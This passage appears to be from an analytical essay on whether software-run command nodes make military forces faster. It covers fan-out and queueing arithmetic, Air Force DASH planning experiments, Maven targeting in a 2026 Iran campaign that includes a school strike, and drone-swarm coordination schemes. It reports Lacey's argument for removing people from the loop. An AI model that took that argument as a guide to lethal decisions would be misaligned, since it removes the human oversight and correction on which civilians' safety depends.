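Bits are also hard to convert into decisions. A 200-word company order contains about 1,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 bits by Zheng and Meister's estimate. A skilled typist could enter it in 100 seconds, but working out what it should contain could take hours. The same difficulty applies to Hick's law, which *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* traces to a 1952 experiment. Hick found that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from 4 options to 16 adds as much time as going from 16 to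 64. But people in such experiments choose from a fixed set of responses, while a commander first has to work out what is happening and what the options are.

People can work on only one problem at a time, which probably matters more for a commander. Zheng and Meister point out that when two tasks compete, the second has to wait, and that even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people cannot have a thousand thoughts at once. Software has no such limit if its owner can afford enough computers.

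Zheng and Meister also note that organisers of StarCraft matches between people and programs limit the programs to a rate of action that people can sustain. Zheng and Meister then predict that machines will excel at every task people now do, because computing power doubles every two years. This doesn't follow. More computing power lets a node consider more options, but its decisions improve only if it can tell a good option from a bad one.

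### How many subordinates one node can direct

The U.S. Marine Corps' rule of three to seven subordinates has no formula, but robotics researchers have one for fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run effectively. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and instruct it.

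An operator who spends 10 seconds on a robot and can then ignore it for 90 gives it 10 seconds out of every 100, or a tenth of the available time. The operator can therefore run ten such robots:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (90 + 10) / 10 = 10

The formula also helps explain the Marine Corps' rule. Suppose a captain needs ten minutes with each lieutenant and can then leave him alone for an hour. The captain's fan-out is 7. If events move so fast that he can leave each lieutenant alone for only 20 minutes, his fan-out falls to 3. A fast-changing situation shortens neglect time, and a commander's involvement in details lengthens interaction time, so both reduce the span. Mission command widens the span because a lieutenant who knows the purpose of his orders can go longer without new ones.

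Studies have found that one person can control only a modest number of robots, called the fan-out. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood relate this number to a robot's activity time and its interaction time. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task levelled off at about eight robots, though they expected the number to depend heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve. In a simulated search and rescue, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of only 1.66, which rose to 2.30 when the robot could make its own plans.

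Researchers still use the formula to plan experiments. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drones on inspection flights, estimated that each drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or the loss of GPS took about 38 seconds. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could run about seven drones. The researchers tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

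For a software node, the formula gives much larger numbers. If the node needed half a second per robot instead of ten, and the neglect time stayed at 90 seconds, its fan-out would be 181. That is the arithmetic behind Hovhaness's premise, but the formula leaves out a good deal:

- Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, add the time an operator takes to choose which robot to deal with next. They also add the time robots spend waiting, either because the operator is busy or because he hasn't noticed that they need help.
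- Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person has to remember what each robot is doing, so interaction time rises with the number of robots.
- They also describe tasks that cannot use more robots. If there are only two targets, a third robot adds nothing, and robots that all start in one corner get in each other's way.
- A related paper by Crandall and Cummings (2007) assumes that the robots are identical and that their tasks are independent.

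Software should be much better than a person at keeping track of 181 robots or noticing that one has stopped. But it can't widen a crowded road or make the tasks in a battle independent. When one platoon moves, it may expose its neighbor's flank, so a decision about the first platoon may require another about the second. Among 181 subordinates, there are 16,290 pairs that might affect each other, compared with 21 among seven. The node has to work out which of these pairs matter, although most never will.

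A high fan-out can also come from poor performance. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach an obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer. In their other example, a robot can work alone for a long time, but only after the operator has written its instructions in formal logic. That extra effort can cancel out the gain. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* suggests that a better way to save effort is to give one command to many robots at once, as an officer does when ordering a platoon to hold a ridge.

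### What happens when requests arrive at random

A fan-out of ten leaves the operator no free time. This could work if the robots needed help in strict rotation, but they get stuck at unpredictable times. If neglect times and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 90 and 10 seconds, a standard queueing calculation shows that each robot waits about 20 seconds on average for the operator. On average, between seven and eight of the ten robots would be working without help, compared with nine under strict rotation.

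The simplest model of a queue shows how quickly such waits can grow:

mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is how many requests a node could settle per hour if it were always busy, and the arrival rate is how many it receives. A request's time in the system includes the wait and the work. If a node can settle 12 requests an hour and receives 10, each request spends 1 / (12 − 10) of an hour, or 30 minutes, in the system. Five of those minutes are work, and the rest is waiting. If the node could settle 120 an hour and still received 10, each would spend about 33 seconds there, so a tenfold increase in the service rate cuts the delay by a factor of 55.

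The gain disappears if the load grows enough. When 118 requests an hour reach the faster node, its delay is 1 / (120 − 118) of an hour, which is 30 minutes again. At two requests an hour from each subordinate, this could happen if the force gave the faster node 59 subordinates, compared with the slower node's five. With 30 subordinates, the faster node would receive 60 requests an hour and its delay would be one minute. It would then have six times the slower node's span and a thirtieth of its delay. Delay rises steeply only near the limit, so a sensible designer would keep the load well below it.

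The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the time each one needs varies at random in the same way as the robots' times above. It also assumes that the node deals with requests one at a time in order of arrival, that nobody withdraws a request, and that the situation lasts long enough for the averages to settle. Combat breaks most of these assumptions. An attack produces a burst of requests, so the worst delays come when they do the most harm. A real headquarters would deal with urgent requests first, which makes the others wait longer.

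The model also assumes that every decision is final. Suppose instead that a tenth of the slower node's decisions are wrong and come back as new requests. It then settles only 10.8 requests an hour for good, and the average time to do so rises from 30 minutes to 75. If a fifth came back, it could not keep up. With 10 new requests an hour, the faster node could get half its decisions wrong and still settle each request for good in an average of 72 seconds.

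This is the best case for bandwidth, because speed can make up for poor decisions if someone notices each mistake and the node can correct it. A vehicle on the wrong road can turn around, but no later decision can undo a missile strike on a school bus, and a reserve sent to the wrong riverbank may take hours to get back.

### How span changes the number of levels

If every node has a span of *s*, meaning it directs *s* subordinates, then *L* levels of nodes can direct *s* to the power *L* vehicles. A force of 4,096 vehicles therefore needs six levels with a span of 4, three with a span of 16, or two with a span of 64. With a span of 4, the six levels contain 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 nodes.

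With fewer levels, a report goes through fewer steps, but each node has more to do. The table combines the two effects, assuming that each node can settle 120 requests an hour and each subordinate sends two an hour. The last column shows the average total delay for a request that passes through every level.

| Span | Levels | Nodes | Requests per node per hour | Average delay at each node | Delay through all levels |
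|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 8 | 32 s | About 3 min |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 32 | 41 s | About 2 min |
| 64 | 2 | 65 | 128 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The flattest force fails because its nodes receive more requests than they can settle. The force with a span of 16 is quickest, but only by about a minute. Its main advantage is that it needs a fifth as many nodes as the force with a span of 4. That would save many salaries if people filled the nodes, but it matters less if each node is a copy of a program.

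With a span of 4, human nodes that can settle 12 requests an hour would take 15 minutes at each level, or 90 minutes through all six. With a span of 16, each would receive 32 requests an hour and fall steadily behind. Under these assumptions, replacing people with faster nodes cuts the delay from 90 minutes to about three, even if the force keeps all its levels. Removing levels as well saves only another minute. These figures exclude the time messages spend in transit, which hardly matters when each node takes 15 minutes but could matter a lot when each takes half a minute.

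### Which decisions software can make faster

Hovhaness's premise is most convincing for decisions that are frequent, similar and easy to check, such as dividing a stretch of river among cameras, choosing routes and sorting images. Software can make many of these decisions at once, and an observer can see whether the cameras cover the whole river. The language model that directed two players in a computer game gave orders faster than any officer could, though in a very simple setting.

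Deciding faster helps much less when information is missing, as with the boats at the river. If a scout needs twenty minutes to report, a program that decides in one second has to wait as long as a colonel would, or else guess, though it could use the time to prepare a plan for each possible report.

The number of decisions also falls at higher levels. At the intervals suggested for 4D/RCS, a section node replans 72 times an hour, a platoon node 12 times and a company node twice. A person who needs five minutes for each plan could not keep up with a section and would have no spare time with a platoon. At company level, the same person would be busy ten minutes an hour. Plans at company and battalion level are harder and take longer than five minutes, but a human commander there also has a staff to prepare them.

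So the case for greater bandwidth is strongest for the sergeant's and lieutenant's posts, where decisions are frequent and most mistakes affect only a few vehicles. It is much weaker for the colonel's post, because he may make only a handful of important decisions in a night. A program that could make a thousand would improve on him only if it made those few decisions better.

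## Whether faster decisions make forces more effective

Hovhaness's third premise is that greater decision bandwidth makes the whole force more efficient and more flexible. This doesn't follow from the second premise, because a headquarters that decides in seconds may still wait half an hour for an aircraft to arrive.

### The decision as a share of the cycle

Suppose a force needs 2 minutes to detect a target, 10 minutes to decide what to do about it, and 18 minutes to move a weapon into range and fire. The cycle takes 30 minutes. If software cuts the decision to 10 seconds, that step becomes 60 times as fast, but the cycle still takes 20 minutes and 10 seconds. It is about 1.5 times as fast as before, and even an instant decision would not improve on that. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law:

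speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p / s)

Here p is the share of the old cycle that the step took, and s is how many times faster the step has become. In the example, p is one third and s is 60.

The force could gain nearly as much without any software. If it kept its weapons closer to the front, so that movement and action took 9 minutes, the cycle would be 1.4 times as fast even if the decision took 10 minutes. Both changes together would make it 2.7 times as fast. The decision aids in the U.S. Military Academy students' simulation also made the process about 1.4 times as fast.

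Deciding may take up only part of the ten minutes. McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, divides the kill chain into five steps: sensors collect information, communicators relay it, processors analyse it, a decider chooses and effectors act. He points out that the OODA loop leaves out communication, although passing information between nodes takes time. American F-35 fighters and Army units, for example, have needed extra relays to exchange data. If a headquarters spends eight of its ten minutes waiting for another service's data, a faster planner can save at most two minutes.

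A 1.5-fold speed-up can still decide an engagement. If a missile launcher drives away after 25 minutes, the force with the 30-minute cycle always misses it, but the faster force has a chance. If the launcher leaves after 15 minutes or stays for an hour, the software makes no difference. Decision speed matters most where the weapon is already in range, as in air defence, because deciding then takes up most of the cycle.

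### More actions at once

One reply is that a faster headquarters can run more attacks at the same time. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official U.S. Air Force article by Henley, quotes Colonel John Ohlund making this point about AI planning tools. A headquarters that makes one decision at a time can make 6 an hour if each takes ten minutes, and 360 an hour if each takes ten seconds.

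The number of attacks that follow depends on the weapons. If the force has twelve launch crews and each attack occupies a crew for 18 minutes, the crews can carry out 40 attacks an hour. The slow headquarters orders only 6, so on average about ten crews are idle. The fast one keeps all twelve busy, which raises the number of attacks almost sevenfold. That is much more than a 1.5-fold gain, but far less than the 60-fold increase in decisions. To use all 360 decisions, the force would need 108 crews and twelve sensors used only to find targets.

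Seven human headquarters making six decisions an hour each could also keep the twelve crews busy, as long as no two picked the same target. The reply is therefore an argument for more decision-makers of any kind. Software's advantage is that another copy probably costs much less than another headquarters staff.

Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an essay by James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College, makes the strongest claim for speed. Lacey argues that any military that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose. He imagines thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, directed by AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person. Decisions would be the bottleneck in that scenario because so many weapons would need orders. But he also thinks both sides may use up their drones and missiles before either wins if the losing side refuses to accept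 defeat. Supply would then be the limit, and faster decisions might only make both sides run out sooner.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

Since 2025 the U.S. Air Force has compared military staffs with and without AI in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and an Air Force software team write the AI tools, and military staff try them on invented battle problems in Las Vegas. The Air Force runs the experiments and announces the results, and the companies presumably hope to sell it software, so both have reasons to want good results.

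In the first experiment, in summer 2025, American and Canadian personnel worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force claimed that with AI the staff made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems, and found three times as many valid solutions. The AI made about as many errors as people did. Because the staff always used the AI second, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Giving half of them the AI first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the AI.

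DASH 2 tested a narrower task, choosing the best available weapon for a target. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes it as a contest between human-only teams and human-machine teams. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. The software produced 400 times as many plans per minute, but some of its plans were unworkable, and the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

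Henley says the software was about as accurate as people, which is compatible with Claude's account if the human teams also made mistakes. A single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90 percent. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and someone has to choose which to carry out. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the ten plans in Claude's account, checking them all would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three.

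DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the most impressive result. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software drew up plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were workable. If each human plan took 19 minutes, the staff produced a workable plan about every 40 minutes, while the best tool produced roughly one a minute. This is good evidence that software can have greater decision bandwidth at a planning task, because the figures cover quality as well as speed.

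The conditions favoured the software. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people often forgot or misremembered, but the best software did not. The winning tool's developer had also reworked every spreadsheet and text in that package so its program could use them. The one-minute figure presumably excludes this work, which a staff in a real war might have to repeat whenever the data changed.

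The 97 percent is also the score of the best of several tools, and a top score picked out after a test tends to overstate how well that tool would do next time. The score also doesn't show that the software had stopped making the weather mistakes of DASH 2, because the simulation could not fully include weather and the organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Breaking Defense also reports that drafting these plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. If all 13 took equally long, automating one would shorten the process by less than 8 percent.

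In May 2026 the Air Force began connecting the steps with an experiment called MASH, which joined three of them: working out what could be done about a target, matching weapons to it, and building a full plan around the match. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and a week later could do five or six. The week of practice probably helped too. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that the data were still being analyzed, and neither article gives measured results for a comparison group.

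Connecting the steps saves time but lets errors accumulate. If each step were right 97 percent of the time, and a mistake in any step spoiled the plan, three steps would produce a good plan 91 percent of the time and thirteen steps only 67 percent. Checks between the steps would raise these rates but take time. The need for approval also slows the process. Ohlund notes that an Air Force battle manager has no power to order a space or cyber attack, so an attack that the software prepares in a minute may still have to wait for a general's approval.

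In September 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported that another round of DASH had ended. This one had a proper baseline because crews worked both with and without the companies' tools. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, says the data support the operators' favourable view but gives no numbers.

These published results all evaluate plans rather than battles, so they don't show whether a force with the faster staff loses fewer aircraft or destroys more of the enemy. In DASH 3, the winning tool also produced better plans as well as faster ones, so if a force did better with that tool, the quality of the plans might be the whole reason. Delaying the tool's plans by 18 minutes in half the runs would show how much the speed itself helped.

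### Targeting with the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the weapons that could strike them. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in exercises with a targeting cell of about 20 people, and that they matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000 staff.

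This comparison is striking but uncontrolled. Probasco's team interviewed people involved with Maven and attended one exercise. The paper is about how the Army developed the system, and it states the comparison without explaining how anyone measured performance. Satellites and data links also improved in the two decades between the two targeting cells. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Economist, gives a more modest figure from Joe O'Callaghan, the colonel who led Maven's development at the corps. He said staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people. Planning an operation is a different job from running a targeting cell, which may explain some of the gap between a tenth and a hundredth.

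Much of the saving probably came from collecting data faster rather than deciding faster. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor. He recalled that before such systems, people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. If that's roughly right, then by Amdahl's law, instant analysis would make the whole process only 1.03 times as fast, while collecting data ten times as fast would make it almost 8 times as fast.

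Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. With 20 people, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. At that rate, a unit would make 24,000 decisions a day. In the 2026 air campaign against Iran, American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, or about 342 a day. Even if staff dismissed nine targets out of ten, one unit would select about seven times as many targets a day as the whole campaign struck.

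The campaign started much faster than that average. CSIS says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day. The staff still had the software when the pace fell, so decision speed was probably not the main limit. More likely, planners had prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, and later strikes depended on aircraft, munitions and finding remaining targets. DefenseScoop mentions a report that President Trump had said there was "practically nothing left to target".

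Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found a smaller increase than CSIS did. The United States and Israel together hit about twice as many targets in the first days in Iran as Israel hit in the opening days of its 2023 bombardment of Gaza. Having two air forces instead of one could account for much of the difference.

Claims about the speed of targeting are larger and less certain. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits computer vision with a tenfold gain and language models with a further fivefold gain. Lacey attributes a fivefold gain to Maven and a tenfold gain to the language model. Both accounts imply a 50-fold gain overall, but neither makes clear what was timed. If targeting did become 50 times as fast, the number of targets struck rose by much less.

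The number of strikes is also a poor measure of success. DefenseScoop reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said early in the campaign that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. Bombing probably contributed to that, but Iran may also have been saving its missiles, and nobody can rerun the campaign without Maven to see what difference it made. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the system, declined to tell Al-Monitor how it had performed. The Pentagon did say that Maven users used about 20 billion tokens, the units of text that language models process, in a single day. That figure measures demand for the software but doesn't measure the quality of decisions.

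On the first day of the war on Iran, a strike destroyed a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an American investigation found the United States responsible. According to Breaking Defense, the reported cause was out-of-date intelligence, and such errors also happened before AI. If one target in a hundred is wrong, a force that strikes 34 targets a day makes a mistake about every three days, and one that strikes 342 makes more than three a day. To keep the daily number of mistakes constant, the error rate has to fall in proportion to the increase in pace. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, hopes that having people and machines check each other will lower the error rate.

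### One operator and a hundred drones

Lacey reports that in DARPA's earlier trials one person could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time, and that China soon announced that one soldier could control 200. He gives no details of the Chinese claim and does not explain what happened in the other 3 percent of the DARPA trials. In a three-hour mission, 3 percent is over five minutes, which would hardly matter if it were scattered seconds but could be disastrous if it were a single stretch during an attack.

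These numbers are far above the eight to twelve robots per operator in the older studies. By the fan-out formula, a person who spends ten seconds on each drone can run 110 only if each works alone for 18 minutes, and 200 only if each works alone for 33 minutes. The drones must therefore have made most of the small decisions themselves, or the operator must have given orders to whole groups. Either way, the result is due largely to the drones' software, and it supports the idea that one node can have a very wide span. It doesn't show whether the force fights better. To test that, DARPA would have to compare one operator and 110 drones with, say, ten operators and the same 110 drones on the same mission.

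### What happens to human judgment

In "Prediction and Judgment", a 2022 article in International Security, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay gave an economic reason to doubt that AI would replace commanders. They treat machine learning as a way to lower the cost of prediction. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper printers increase the demand for ink. Prediction is used with data and with judgment, which determines what the prediction is for and what risks are worth taking. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that cheaper prediction makes data and judgment more valuable, and that people will matter more in war. They also expect enemies to attack the data and the judgment.

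The results of 2025 and 2026 support the part about data. The winning tool in DASH 3 needed a team of people to prepare its inputs, and bad data reportedly led to the strike on the school. The part about judgment is harder to assess. DASH 3's software weighed risk, fuel, timing and routes, which officers would normally say takes judgment, and the best tool outperformed them under those conditions. But people had written the commander's intent that the tool worked from and set the standards for a workable plan.

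Judgment can also become more valuable without requiring more people. If 20 staff do the work of 2,000, each person's choices affect a hundred times as much of the operation, so good judgment matters more even though the army needs far fewer officers. Even Lacey, who wants people out of the loop, expects staff officers to need a deeper understanding of war than ever. In his scheme, before the fighting starts, they write that understanding into a commander's intent of tens of thousands of pages. Goldfarb and Lindsay's case against automated command is strongest if people cannot write their judgment down in advance because the important choices depend on events nobody foresaw.

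Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, believe that war is mostly like that. They describe two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025. In the first, a team planning for a war game set in the Pacific used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged its use at the start, but the team turned to it as soon as they could. Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed only thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan because "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

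In the other exercise, student strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. None of them mentioned Taiwan, and it didn't appear in the software's output either. A human facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models, by design, can only extend patterns from their training data, even when a new situation requires more.

That is too much to conclude from one exercise. The students missed Taiwan as well, so the exercise doesn't show that people in general are better at noticing what is absent. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026 standards. Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal and report no comparison between several teams with the software and several without it.

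The first exercise is more useful because it shows how a fast plan can waste time. Half an hour spent on a flawed plan is longer than the human staffs in DASH 3 typically took to write their own. The exercise also complicates Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. The team had more need for judgment because the software had left something out, but seeing its plan made them worse at using their judgment. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem themselves before they ask the software, which protects their judgment but gives up some of the speed.

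### What the studies leave unmeasured

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) list eight criteria of effective command in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They examined 240 documented testing practices to see how well existing methods suit agentic systems (software that pursues a goal through many steps on its own). The studies above cover few of these criteria, though the list was not designed to assess those studies.

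| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from DASH, Maven and the War College |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality | An accurate, complete and relevant picture | Reported failure at Minab; organisers supplied the data in DASH 3 |
| Situational awareness | A commander whose understanding is accurate and current | No figures |
| Understanding | Correct interpretation of what the situation means | One team that overlooked its resource limits for 30 minutes |
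| Shared awareness | The same picture across shifts, echelons and partners | No figures |
| Decision quality | Appropriate and correct decisions | Share of workable plans in DASH 3 |
| Decision timeliness | Decisions within the time required | Time per plan in DASH |
| Synchronization | Coordinated actions and resources | Strikes per day in Iran, at best an indirect sign |
| Calibrated trust and oversight | Reliance that matches the system's performance, so that people can override it | Participants' remarks |

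The only figures from a comparison with people are for timeliness and decision quality. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH 2, but Henley reports none of it. Shared awareness and synchronization matter most for Hovhaness's proposal, which depends on cooperation between echelons, but the experiments concentrated on single planning teams. Richard and colleagues similarly criticise the OODA loop for following one decision-maker through a cycle and leaving out how echelons interact and who may authorise what. The 30-minute example has the same limitation.

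Officers may trust software more or less than its reliability warrants. A lieutenant in DASH 3 said that she came to trust the software more because its plans were a good starting point, though some were only "80% solutions". To know whether her trust was well placed, the Air Force would need to count separately how often officers accepted good plans and how often they accepted bad ones. Richard and colleagues argue that agentic systems are harder to supervise because their behaviour changes over time and leaves people less time to intervene. They leave how to test this to later research.

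## Whether software should keep the human ranks

Hovhaness, writing in Naked Capitalism, expects software to emulate the human command hierarchy and also to improve on it. These aims may conflict. A drone force that copied the ranks of an infantry battalion would keep echelons that exist partly because an officer can direct only a few subordinates, a limit that may not apply to software. Whether the force should keep those echelons depends on what other purposes they serve.

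### Why hierarchies exist

In the 1970s, the American organisation theorist Jay Galbraith described organisations as systems for processing information. The more uncertain a task is, the more information people have to exchange while doing it. A ferry crew that makes the same crossing every day can follow written rules. When something happens that the rules don't cover, the crew refers it to a superior who can see how it affects the other ferries.

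As uncertainty grows, these exceptions overload the people at the top. The organisation can then use either of the two remedies in van Creveld's remark. It can reduce the information it needs, by keeping spare resources or giving each unit everything it needs for its own task, or it can process more, by investing in better information systems or letting units settle matters directly with one another. Armies have often chosen to process more. Simonetti and Tripodi describe how general staffs became more complex between the world wars to handle more information. Software at a control node is another investment in processing information.

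Roy Radner, an economist, modelled how sharing out work affects delay in "The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing" (1993). His processors, which could be clerks or computers, add up numbers, and each can add one number per step. A single processor needs 40 steps to add 40 numbers. Eight processors can take five numbers each and finish their shares in 5 steps, but then someone has to combine the eight totals. If one processor collects the other seven totals, that takes 7 more steps, or 12 altogether. If the processors combine their totals in pairs, eight totals become four, then two, then one, which takes only 3 more steps, or 8 altogether. When the numbers divide evenly among the processors and the number of processors is a power of two, the rule is:

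delay = N / P + log₂ P

Here N is the number of items and P is the number of processors. The pairs form a tree, which is faster because its members work at the same time. Adding processors soon stops helping, since twenty and forty processors both need 7 steps.

The tree saves less time when each step is faster. If each step takes an officer one minute, eight officers in a tree finish 32 minutes sooner than one officer alone. If each step takes a program a thousandth of a second, a single program finishes in 0.04 seconds and the tree is unnecessary. Adding is an easy case, though. The standard method for matching drones to posts at the lowest total cost needs about a thousand times as much work for ten times as many drones, so dividing the problem could still be worthwhile in a very large force.

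Faster computers help less when the information they need is far away. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that economic planners cannot collect everything that people on the spot know, because much of it concerns particular times and places. A drone that detects smoke drifting across its post can move 50 m at once, or send video to a distant node and wait for an answer. An essay in Small Wars Journal argues that platoons and companies with their own small drones can find targets, coordinate fire and assess the results in minutes, without waiting for a distant headquarters.

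Once software fills the nodes, limited attention and the time needed to combine reports mostly stop being reasons for ranks. Drones also don't need leaders they know and trust, as soldiers do. Local information is still a reason to make some decisions at low levels, but this may require only a program on each drone, not six levels of nodes above it. Checking also remains useful, because a mistake by a program that plans for the whole force can affect all of it.

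### Four ways to cover a sector

Suppose 90 drones watch 18 km of river, one every 200 m, and an attack destroys the 30 drones in the northern 6 km. The other 60 can still cover the river if they spread out to one every 300 m. The drone with the farthest to go must fly almost 6 km, which takes about six and a half minutes at 15 m per second. To compare ways of organising the move, assume that the computers running the control nodes survive, that each message takes a tenth of a second, that each node or drone handles one message at a time, and that calculations take no time.

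In a copied hierarchy, a company node directs three platoon nodes, each with six section nodes, and each section node directs five drones. The northern sections have no drones left, so the problem goes up to the company node. It assigns 9 km to each of the other two platoons, which assign 1.5 km to each section, and the sections assign 300 m to each drone. Reports and orders add up to 155 messages, but nodes on the same level work at the same time, so the delay is only 2.7 seconds. The typical failure is a summary that leaves out something important. For example, the company node may receive a count of 60 drones but no report that ten of them have too little charge for a long flight.

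With a **flat centre**, one node receives 60 reports and sends 60 orders, which takes 12 seconds. It has every drone's battery level, so it avoids the company node's mistake. But if its map is wrong, the whole line is wrong, and if the node fails, no drone gets new orders.

In a mesh of equals, every drone tells every other drone where it is. They all then apply the same rule, which assigns the northernmost drone to the northernmost post, the next drone to the next post, and so on. If each of the 60 drones messages the others separately, they send 60 × 59 = 3,540 messages, which takes about 12 seconds because many pairs can exchange messages at once. If each drone can broadcast to all the others, 60 messages and 6 seconds are enough.

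The mesh fails when the drones have different records of which drones have survived. If a drone near the northern end misses a message from one ahead of it, it will calculate its position as one place too far up the line, fly to its neighbour's post and leave its own empty. The contributor to *postmodern warfare* who doubted perfect coordination was thinking of the Byzantine generals problem, in which separated commanders must agree on a plan even though some of their messages may be false.

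**Bidding.** The Contract Net Protocol, an early system of this kind, allocated tasks by negotiation instead of command (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*). In the river example, an auctioneer announces one post at a time, every drone without a post bids its flying distance, and the lowest bid wins. That takes 60 announcements, 1,830 bids and 60 awards. All 1,950 messages go through the auctioneer, so the last drone gets its post after 195 seconds.

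The result also depends on which posts the auctioneer sells first. If it starts in the north, no drone flies more than 6 km. If it starts in the south, nearby drones take the southern posts and every third drone is left over. The northernmost post then goes to a drone more than 17 km away, which needs almost 20 minutes to reach it. The overall plan is bad even though each post goes to the closest available drone. Letting the drones swap posts afterwards would fix it but would require more messages.

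| Form | Messages | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied hierarchy | 155 | 2.7 s | A summary omits something important |
| Flat centre | 120 | 12 s | One error or breakdown affects every drone |
| Mesh of equals | 3,540, or 60 broadcasts | 12 s, or 6 s | Drones work from different lists of survivors |
| Bidding | 1,950 | 195 s | Cheap early awards lead to expensive later ones |

The copied hierarchy is the quickest, but it saves only nine seconds over the flat centre on a move that takes more than six minutes, which is a weak reason to keep the ranks. They become more useful if messages are slow. If jamming made each message take 10 seconds, the hierarchy would need four and a half minutes and the flat centre 20 minutes. A designer could also combine the forms, for example by having a centre draw boundaries and letting the drones space themselves out inside them.

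### Experiments with teams of AI agents

This arithmetic assumes that every node reasons perfectly, but language models don't. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It compared a single agent with small teams that had the same tools and total computing budget.

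In independent teams, the agents work alone and a program combines their answers. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it. In decentralised teams, all members talk to one another, and hybrid teams have an orchestrator and some direct talk between members. The table shows how each structure changed the success rate relative to a single agent on three of the six tasks, and how much extra work coordination required.

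| Team structure | Financial analysis | Crafting in Minecraft | Software repair | Coordination overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | +57% | −70% | −15% | 58% |
| Centralised | +81% | −50% | −3% | 285% |
| Decentralised | +75% | −42% | −5% | 263% |
| Hybrid | +73% | −39% | −2% | 515% |

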